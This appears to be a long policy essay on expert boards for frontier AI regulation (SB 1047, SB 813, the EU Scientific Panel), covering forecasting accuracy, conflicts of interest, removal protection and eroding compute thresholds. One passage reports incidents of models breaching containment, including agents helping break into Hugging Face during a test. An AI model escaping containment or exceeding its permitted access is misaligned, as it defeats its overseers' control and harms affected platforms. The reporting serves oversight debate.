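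An older study covers more questions. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the shorter-term questions. Across all of them, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, both groups expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI models went on to achieve:

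| Benchmark | Subject | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts assigned each actual result 2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still less than 50%.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the expert panel in August 2025, found much the same pattern when he compared forecasts with results more than a year later. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve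 a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated it.

Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, but by September it was 94 percent. He gives two main reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts assumed that it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. Second, he misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from doing well. Todd's post is a review of his own work, not a systematic study, but a board looking at early warning signs could easily make both mistakes.

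Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, and others have been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72 percent to around 90, but it ended the year near 80.

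People who specialize in fast AI progress have also overestimated its speed. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to roughly 75 percent, using data up to July 2026.

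This evidence suggests that AI experts predict AI better than other careful people do, but still not well. They have more often underestimated the speed of progress than overestimated it. According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. This is a drawback for a board like SB 1047's, whose rules on financial interests would have excluded them.

### Setting thresholds with imperfect forecasts

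If a board's experts underestimate progress, they may leave a threshold too high for too long. How serious this is depends on where the progress comes from. If developers make models more capable by using more compute, the new models pass the existing threshold and the law covers them automatically, but better data or training methods may produce a dangerous model that stays below it. The forecasts above cover how well the best models will score and do not separate these two causes. A board would need narrower forecasts, such as the least compute that could produce a model capable of helping with a biological weapon.

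SB 1047's list of evidence would not have directed the agency to that question. The bill would have required the agency to consider the compute used to train dangerous *covered* models, which by definition were already above the threshold. Signs of danger below the threshold would have had to come from the scientific literature or outside comments, which the agency also had to consider. Experts on the board could have noticed such signs but could not have made the agency draft a lower threshold.

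The choice of experts would matter as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median of a large panel smooths out much of this disagreement, but if a board has only one AI safety expert, a Governor who appoints a different, equally qualified person could get quite different advice.

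*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that survey answers can also depend on how a question is worded, who takes part and which figure participants saw first. This last effect, known as anchoring, is a particular risk for a board whose members see the agency's proposed number before producing their own.

One remedy is the Delphi method, which the review describes as a structured process of repeated, anonymous feedback. Each member would first privately estimate how much compute a dangerous model needs. Members would then see the range of estimates and the reasons for them, without names, and estimate again. A board could do this before it reads the agency's draft, and publish the range along with its vote. The method would not correct an error that all the members share, so the board would still need a way to act quickly when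 a model surprises everyone.

This is an argument against a board that sets a number only once a year. The case for experts who can read evaluations still holds, because judging a completed test is a different task from predicting next year's score.

### When an agency overrules its experts

Expert advice may also have no effect if the authority that receives it can reject it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has long consulted committees of outside experts whose votes do not bind it. In November 2020, one committee reviewed aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and voted heavily against the claim that the trial evidence showed it worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it cleared a protein from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned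 after the approval.

In one famous case, an FDA advisory committee's public vote made it obvious that the agency had rejected the committee's advice, and the agency had to explain itself. An adviser's objection in a private memo doesn't have that effect. A single case can't show how often the FDA rejects its committees' advice.

SB 1047's board would have had more power than an FDA advisory committee because it would have had a veto. The EU's Scientific Panel has a role closer to that of an FDA committee, but the panel is new, and it is not yet clear how the AI Office will treat advice it dislikes.

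The dispute over aducanumab was partly about what the trials had shown. It was also about how much uncertainty patients with a terrible disease should have to accept, a question that expertise in neurology does not settle.

### Acceptable risk and the case for lay members

A vote on a compute threshold also mixes factual questions with value judgments. Suppose, as an invented example, that all nine members of SB 1047's board agree that a lower threshold would bring ten more developers under the law, cost them $50 million a year in total, and cut the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The weapons expert may have supplied the probabilities, but has no special authority on whether the reduction is worth the money. Someone who lives near a likely target, or who works for one of the ten developers, has at least as good a claim to be heard on that question.

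The Californian bills left much of the judgment about acceptable risk to the people applying them. SB 1047's thresholds were meant to capture models that pose a "significant" risk, and the bill required developers to prevent "unreasonable" risks. SB 813 required the commission's advanced standards to include criteria for whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, the people it affects, and the severity and likelihood of harm. Experts can estimate severity and likelihood, but whether a level of risk is appropriate depends partly on what people value.

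Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that supported SB 813, described a division of labor in which the state sets the outcomes it wants, such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts verify whether AI systems achieve them. But the seven commissioners would have done some of both, deciding what a safe system must achieve and how an auditor should check it.

Some evidence suggests that experts view AI differently from the people they would be protecting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. The gap was wider on whether AI would make people better at difficult decisions, where 58.3 percent of experts and 36.9 percent of the public expected an improvement. The two groups were almost equally pessimistic about AI's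 effect on personal relationships. These answers are predictions, and the experts may be right. The survey did not measure how much risk respondents would tolerate. But a board made up entirely of experts could be more optimistic about AI than the public without its members noticing.

Lay or civil-society members could ask why a risk is worth taking when the other members have stopped asking. They also force specialists to explain themselves in ordinary language, which makes weak reasoning easier to spot. And people who bear a risk without sharing in the profits have a fair claim to some say over it. SB 813's commission had seats for such members, whereas SB 1047's board would have included them only if the Senate Rules Committee had chosen them.

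The case for lay seats has limits. One person from an advocacy group cannot speak for 39 million Californians, and may have positions as firm as any company's. On a nine-member board, a lay seat may also take the place of a second biologist. In a technical dispute, lay members could end up following the most persuasive expert.

The legislature can avoid part of the problem by making the value judgments itself. SB 1047 made some of these judgments by defining which harms counted as critical. It could also have required the agency to state, in each draft regulation, its estimate of the risk separately from the level of risk it was willing to accept. Lay members could then have disputed the acceptable level without first checking the biology behind the estimate.

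## Conflicts of interest and protection from removal

People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, and may still own shares in those companies. SB 1047 would have barred anyone with a current stake in a regulated company from the board but reserved a seat for the AI industry, and few people could have satisfied both rules.

### SB 1047's three conditions

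In the final text, the California Legislature set three conditions for all nine members:

- A member must be free of direct and indirect external influence and may not "seek or take instructions from another".
- A member may not take any action or hold any occupation, paid or unpaid, that is incompatible with the member's duties.
- A member may not have a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board", either at the time of appointment or during the term.

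Much of this wording derives from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which imposes nearly the same duties on members of national privacy regulators. California voters approved similar language in 2020 for the board of the state's Privacy Protection Agency. That board's members also face limits on which companies they may work for after they leave. SB 1047 had no such limit, so a member of its board could have voted on audit rules and joined a frontier developer the next month. California's general ethics law would only have barred the former member from lobbying the agency for pay during the first year after leaving.

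The ban on financial interests leaves two terms open, one of which is who counts as regulated by the board. Strictly speaking, the board regulated nobody, because it voted on regulations that the Government Operations Agency issued. The ban is most sensibly read as covering the companies subject to those regulations, which are developers of covered models and the firms that audit them.

The section on the board also does not define "financial interest". A court might have borrowed the definition in California's Political Reform Act, which counts investments of $2,000 or more and income of $500 or more over the previous year, but leaves out diversified mutual funds. Without a similar exception, owning Alphabet shares through a retirement fund could have disqualified almost anyone.

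### Who could fill the industry seat

The table applies the conditions to the most obvious candidates for the industry seat.

| Candidate | Eligible? | Knowledge of frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee of a covered developer | No | Current and detailed |
| Former employee who still owns shares | No | Detailed, but aging |
| Former employee who has sold the shares | Yes | Detailed, but aging |
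| Engineer at a developer below the compute threshold | Yes, while the threshold stays where it is | Good on methods, weaker on the largest training runs |
| Employee of a chip or cloud company | Doubtful if the company owns part of a covered developer | Good on hardware, weaker on safety testing |
| Founder of a company that builds products on other firms' models | Probably | Usually limited |
| Employee of a firm that audits covered developers | Probably not | Good on testing, weaker on training |

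A former employee with no shares is the best fit, because they could tell the board how a developer measures training compute or where it tends to cut a safety test short. But much of a senior engineer's pay comes as shares, which private companies often restrict employees from selling, so taking a part-time public post could mean giving up a lot of money. A former employee might also hope to return to the industry, which would give them a reason to avoid offending developers. The text did not treat the prospect of a future job as a financial interest.

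The rule fails to cover companies that the board could soon regulate. The engineer at the invented developer, which plans a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, can sit on the board under the original threshold. If the board then lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25, the developer becomes a regulated company, and the engineer must give up either the job or the seat. The rule therefore lets the engineer take part in the vote that matters most to their employer. The Political Reform Act would probably have required the engineer to sit out that vote, but a better rule for SB 1047 would have covered any company that a pending proposal could bring under the law.

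Other seats raise milder versions of the problem. The ban on incompatible occupations extends to unpaid work, so it might have excluded an open-source volunteer who helps maintain a modified version of a covered model. An academic might own no shares in a developer but run a laboratory on its grants or donated computing time. It is unclear whether a grant to a university counts as the academic's own financial interest, but the academic would have a reason to keep the developer happy.

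Someone who knew frontier development well could have filled the industry seat. But that knowledge goes out of date, and the bill excluded the people with the newest knowledge.

### No instructions, but no security either

Under SB 1047, board members could not take instructions from the Governor, but they served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them. The Governor could have dismissed the five of the nine members appointed by that office without giving a reason. The ban on instructions also applied only to the members, so a Governor could have announced a preferred threshold in a speech, and a member who wanted to stay on the board could have voted for it without having received an instruction.

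Suppose the Governor wants to raise the compute threshold and the agency drafts a regulation to do so. The legislature's four appointees and the AI safety expert vote against it, and the draft fails five to four. The Governor dismisses the expert and appoints a replacement. California law generally lets a new appointee serve for up to a year while Senate confirmation is pending, so the replacement can vote almost immediately. The draft then passes five to four without anyone having given or taken an instruction.

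The GDPR bans members of privacy regulators from taking instructions and also protects them from removal. They can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. SB 1047 repeated the duty of independence but left out this protection, which makes the duty easier to keep.

This choice has a reasonable defense. The board could have blocked safety rules indefinitely, and voters could not directly remove its members, so an elected official arguably needed that power. Dismissing a biologist after an awkward vote would also attract attention, and the biologist would be free to explain what had happened. The Governor could not have dismissed the legislature's four appointees.

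A middle option would have been a fixed term with dismissal only for stated misconduct. SB 813 gave its appointed commissioners four-year terms but included no rule on dismissal. In California, officers without a fixed term serve at their appointer's pleasure by default, so SB 813's commissioners would probably have had somewhat more security than SB 1047's members.

### The EU panel and SB 813's business seats

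The EU's ban on members who work for or have a contract with an AI provider is broader than SB 1047's conditions in one respect. The European Commission requires independence from "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, whatever the size of the company or its models. The engineer in the example above could not have joined the EU panel. The rule can also affect researchers outside the commercial industry, because a "provider" can be a public body or an organization that releases its system free of charge.

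Members must also publish declarations of interest and a commitment to act in the public interest. Publication lets journalists and rival experts check for ties that the Commission missed. The Commission's rules require possible conflicts to be considered for each task as well as at appointment. Those who assign the work must take them into account when choosing a rapporteur or contributor, so an expert can stay on the panel without working on a particular model. Before receiving a company's confidential information, members must declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will protect it.

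The panel is large enough to take an expert with a conflict of interest off a task, whereas a single conflict on SB 1047's board could have left it with no expert in a specialty. The panel has no members who are currently training frontier models, so it has to get their knowledge through information requests, which the AI Office can refuse.

SB 813 takes the opposite approach with its two business seats. The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in July 2026 had no conflict-of-interest rule for any commissioner. A serving executive of a frontier developer could have taken the larger company's seat, and the accountant could have come from a firm hoping to sell the audits the commission would write standards for.

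The same text required the commission to consider conflicts of interest when it drew up procedures for suspending auditors. The commissioners themselves would have had to follow only the state's general ethics law. Having business members would have given the commission more current knowledge than SB 1047's board, but it would also have let companies help write the standards by which auditors would judge them. Still, everyone would have known whom the business members spoke for, so they might have done less damage than an academic with an undisclosed consulting contract.

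### Capture and the evidence on financial ties

These rules all guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Capture can therefore make rules too strict as well as too weak. A large frontier developer might oppose any threshold at first, then support a low one that subjects its smaller rivals to the same paperwork.

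Money is only one route to capture. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. They named these channels most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
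|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Influence through social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts reflect what a small group of people believed, not how much any channel changed policy. But they suggest that SB 1047's conflict rules covered a fairly narrow channel of influence. A ban on owning shares does not address the agency's choice of topics or the board's dependence on others for information about unreleased models.

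Better evidence on financial conflicts comes from the FDA's advisory committees, whose members disclose their financial ties and vote in public. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings on drugs between 1997 and 2011. She compared how often members with and without financial ties voted for the company whose drug was under review.

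Members with ties only to that company had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. For a member who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of voting for the company, the first increase raises that chance to about 60 percent and the second to about 83 percent.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors behaved differently. Their odds were 1.16 times those of members without ties, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This may be because their interests roughly cancelled out, or because companies compete to hire the most respected specialists, who have less reason to please any one of them.

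Financial ties could not be randomly assigned in the study, so the money may not have caused all of the difference. Some members may have joined a company's advisory board because they already admired its drugs. This may not matter much to a legislature choosing a board, since an exclusive tie predicts a favorable vote either way.

Bias in individual votes also does not necessarily change a committee's decision. Lurie, Almeida, Stine and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing the members with conflicts would have made most votes less favorable to the drug under review but would not have reversed any majority.

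Members with conflicts of interest can decide a close vote. In February 2005, an FDA committee voted 17 to 13 to keep the painkiller Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to allow the return of Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn over heart risks. *10 Voters on Panel Backing Pain Pills Had Industry Ties* (New York Times, 2005) found that ten members had recent ties to the makers of such drugs, and that nine of the ten had supported each drug. Without their votes, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx.

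A nine-member board can easily split five to four, so a single biased member could decide the outcome. The FDA results may also not apply to AI because an FDA committee usually considers one company's product, and a competitor may benefit if it fails. A compute threshold applies to every developer, so a member with shares in four frontier companies might have four reasons to oppose lowering it, and those interests would not offset each other.

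The same caution applies to the working groups in the signed version of SB 813. Including engineers from competing companies should help stop one company from shaping the criteria around its own product, but it is a weaker safeguard when all the companies want the same thing.

### When competitors control a state board

Federal antitrust law gives state legislators another reason to consider how many board seats industry holds. States can normally restrict competition without violating that law, but their immunity doesn't automatically extend to a board run by people who compete in the market it regulates.

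The leading case is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth whitening by people without dental licenses, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these providers and their suppliers to stop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, charged the board with unlawfully excluding competitors. The board replied that it was immune because it was a state agency.

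The US Supreme Court rejected that defense 6–3. If active market participants make up a "controlling number" of a board's decision-makers, the board keeps its immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not participate in the same market and must have the power to veto or change a decision. The supervisor must also actually review the substance of the decision, since being able to do so is not enough.

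"Controlling number" need not mean a majority. The FTC's staff wrote in guidance later in 2015 that a minority can control a board through a veto, tradition or practice. The three dissenting justices had complained that the Court's majority gave states no clear number.

Of the nine members of SB 1047's board, the industry and open-source members would have been the most likely to be market participants, but the ban on financial interests would have excluded anyone working for a regulated developer. Even if the Senate Rules Committee had chosen two more people from the industry, the four would have been short of a majority and subject to the same ban, so the board would very probably have kept its immunity.

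SB 813's commission came closer, because in the July version three of its seven members, the two business representatives and the accountant, could have been market participants. The bill set no quorum, so if two of the other four had missed a meeting, those three could have outvoted the remaining two.

But they would not all have been competing in the same market. If the commission had set criteria for AI auditors that favored accounting firms over small safety laboratories, the accountant would have had a competitor's interest in the result, while the business members would have been customers. A challenger would therefore have struggled to show that competitors controlled the decision. The commission also had no power to order anyone out of the market, which the dentists had tried to do. McNerney could have removed most of the remaining risk by letting the Business and Consumer Services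 Agency veto or change the standards before they took effect.

### The end of removal protection at the FTC

The Constitution limits how far Congress can protect members of federal boards from dismissal. Congress long gave the heads of many agencies "for-cause" protection, which meant the President could dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the FTC's commissioners, reasoning that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. An independent federal AI commission would have followed the same model.

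In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal that the statute allowed. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

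Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone. He reasoned that officers who carry out federal law are therefore using the President's power, and that the President can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. The FTC makes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The majority classed all three as executive powers, so Congress could not protect the commissioners from removal.

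Roberts also doubted that protection from removal makes experts neutral. He wrote that independent agencies remain subject to politics even when the President doesn't control them, and that they often become more responsive to Congress instead. He also argued that voters can more easily tell whom to blame when one person is in charge.

Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should be treated differently. For an AI commission, the disagreement is over whether it is worse to have experts whom no elected official can dismiss or a President who can dismiss an expert for concluding that a favored company's model is unsafe. Congress can no longer settle that question if the commission has executive power.

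### What Congress could still create

The ruling does not cover every kind of federal body. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own work, and it distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Every justice in the six-member majority except Justice Thomas joined this part of the opinion. The table applies this reasoning to powers that a federal AI body might have. Entries marked "probably" are inferences, since no court has ruled on such a body.

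| Power of the federal body | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Writing binding rules on thresholds or audits | No |
| Suing or fining developers | No |
| Approving another agency's rules, as SB 1047's board would have done | Probably not |
| Licensing IVOs, or suspending their licenses | Probably not |
| Studying frontier models and reporting to Congress | Probably yes |

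The approval power is the least certain of these. A board that votes on regulations but doesn't draft them still helps decide what private companies must do if a regulation cannot take effect without its approval. The majority's statement that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties seems broad enough to include that.

The Federal Reserve is a poor precedent for protecting members of an AI commission from removal. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court allowed Lisa Cook to stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continued, by five votes to four according to the Texas Standard. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as a narrow one, that the administration had not let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter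 and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads it more broadly, as upholding removal protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". That tradition comes from the early national banks, and an AI commission has no equivalent.

Congress could also have a cabinet secretary appoint the members and supervise their work, which could make them "inferior officers". Earlier cases let Congress limit the dismissal of some inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* leaves the future of those limits in doubt. Even if the limits survive, members supervised by a secretary would not be very independent.

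If Congress ignored the ruling and gave an AI commission for-cause protection, the courts would probably strike down the protection and leave the rest of the law in place, as they have in similar cases. The President would then control a powerful commission that Congress had meant to be independent. A drafter could add a clause ending the commission's rule-making powers if its members lost their protection.

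Congress could also make dismissals less useful to the President. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation. Suppose a federal copy of SB 1047's board had nine members, no more than five of them from one party, and needed six votes to approve any regulation. The President could fire the four members from outside the President's party, but the remaining five could not approve regulations. To get the sixth vote, the President would need the Senate to confirm a friendlier member from outside the party.

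The law would have to require six votes rather than two-thirds of the members *present*, or the five could meet alone and approve whatever they liked. Even a six-vote requirement protects only the existing rules. A President who opposed a lower compute threshold could fire four members and leave their seats empty while developers trained dangerous models below the existing threshold.

A commission that only investigates and reports would avoid this problem. Its members could publish a finding that a model was dangerous without risking their posts, but any action on it would have to come from Congress or an agency under the President's control.

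## Power to change the compute threshold

The main power SB 1047 gave its board was a veto over changes to the compute threshold. The EU's Scientific Panel has no vote on the EU's threshold, but it can ask the AI Office to act on a single model, even one below the threshold. Both arrangements address the problem that developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

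### Yearly revision in SB 1047

The Government Operations Agency had to update both starting thresholds, 10^26 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, every year from 2027. The California Legislature told the agency to aim for a definition of covered models that reflected technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and that applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency also had to consider the compute used to train dangerous covered models, similar federal thresholds and input from outside groups when setting the thresholds.

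These factors gave the agency little direction. Covered models were already above the threshold, so the agency could not tell from their compute whether to lower it. The obvious federal comparison was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, two years before the agency's first deadline. "Technological developments" would have let the agency consider efficiency gains, though the bill did not say how much weight to give them.

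The bill also set no limit on the size or direction of a change, so the agency could have proposed raising the threshold tenfold or cutting it to a hundredth of its value. It is unclear whether the agency could have revised the threshold more than once a year after an unexpected development, and any extra revision would still have needed the board's approval.

If the agency had not adopted a regulation before 2027, the original thresholds would have stayed in force "until the regulation is adopted". The drafters seem to have overlooked that adoption and approval are separate steps. If the agency had adopted a regulation in December and the board had not approved it until March, a literal reading would have ended the old thresholds in December and started the new ones in March, with no threshold in force between them. A court would probably have kept the old thresholds in force until March,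 because otherwise the law would have covered nobody, but a developer that began training in February could have argued that no threshold applied.

The fine-tuning threshold helps determine who is responsible for a modified model. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model using compute above the threshold becomes a developer with their own duties. Below it, the drafters generally meant the modified model to count as a "derivative", and the original developer must take reasonable care that derivatives do not cause critical harm. Lowering the threshold therefore moves responsibility from the company that made the model to the people who modify it.

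The bill would have barred developers of covered models from stopping employees who wanted to tell the Attorney General about a dangerous model, including one the law did not cover because it fell below the threshold. The Attorney General could then have passed the complaint to the Governor or published it. But the bill had no procedure for sending it to the agency or the board, the two bodies that could have changed the threshold.

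### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses such risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. The provider, meaning the company or body that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

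The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. The Act also lists benchmark results and the model's degree of autonomy. Designation brings the same duties as passing the threshold: assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against attack.

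The Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power granted by an existing law. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

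| | SB 1047 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a new model | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Effect of passing it | Model is covered if it also meets the cost condition | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest |
| Who changes it | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Timetable | Every year | When necessary |
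| Dangerous model below it | Outside the law until the threshold falls | Commission can designate it |
| Experts' role | Veto | Advice and alerts |

California requires an annual review of the compute threshold, but the EU does not. In July 2026, nearly two years after the AI Act entered into force, the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the original threshold of 10^25. An outdated threshold is less serious in the EU, however, because the Commission can designate an individual model of concern without changing the rule for everyone.

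### How a qualified alert works

The Scientific Panel can start that process with a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the legal grounds for an alert, and the panel's working rules set out the procedure.

1. **Suspicion.** The panel needs "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The first ground involves no compute test at all.
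2. **Drafting.** Members can begin on their own initiative. They can draw on published research, their own tests and hearings with outsiders. Getting a company's internal documents is harder, because only an appointed rapporteur can ask the AI Office for them, and the members behind an alert may have to wait for such an appointment.
3. **Contents.** The alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Members can add anything else they consider relevant.
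4. **Vote.** A majority of the whole panel, 31 of 60 members, must agree.
5. **Submission.** The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
6. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to close it or launch measures. It can demand information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk, which can extend to withdrawing the model from the market. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
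7. **Follow-up.** If the AI Office launches a measure, the secretariat appoints a small team from the panel to advise on it.

The two-week limit applies only to the decision whether to act. An evaluation or a designation would take longer. The European Commission's rules require the AI Office to give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for a company's documents, but not when it closes an alert. Thirty-one experts could therefore warn that a model is dangerous without being told why the office closed their alert.

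### No announced alert so far

By November 25, 2026, the Commission had not announced any qualified alert. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the panel's transparency rules require the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts. The rules also allow the secretariat to withhold confidential business information.

The Commission had expected to rely heavily on the panel's alerts. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full enforcement powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to use the alerts to monitor models during that year. But it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months.

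Once its full powers took effect, the AI Office used them without waiting for an alert. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

The panel's special meeting on October 9 dealt with incidents in which companies lost control of their models. In the best-known incident, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to a second round of requests, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in which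 a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

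The panel has influenced an investigation without issuing an alert, its strongest power. Members may have seen little point in gathering 31 votes to request something the AI Office was already doing. An alert would matter more if the AI Office were reluctant to act, or if members knew of a dangerous model that the office had not noticed.

### How efficiency wears down a threshold

Suppose that in January 2027 a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to give useful help with a biological weapon. Better data, model designs and training methods reduce that requirement every year. By January 2029, it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if it improves sixfold.

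| Date | Compute needed, threefold a year | Compute needed, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| January 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| January 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The slower rate is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction each year, so sixfold lies just outside it. Later estimates based on broader sets of benchmarks have tended to be higher.

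These estimates may be a poor guide for a regulator. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed to train a model that can help someone make a weapon may fall faster or slower. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many of the gains depend on scale, and that small models have improved much less than the usual averages imply. If so, a developer with a modest budget would take longer to reproduce a dangerous capability than the table suggests.

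This example applies four rules to three hypothetical models that developers finish in January 2029. The first two models have the dangerous capability if progress is threefold, and all three have it if progress is sixfold.

| Rule | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Fixed at 10^25, as in the EU | Caught | Caught | Missed, unless the Commission designates it |
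| Revised yearly, assuming threefold progress (1.1 × 10^25) | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Lowered to 2.8 × 10^24 | Caught | Caught | Caught, needlessly if progress is threefold |

(In California the cost condition of $100 million would probably have excluded the two smaller models whatever the board approved.)

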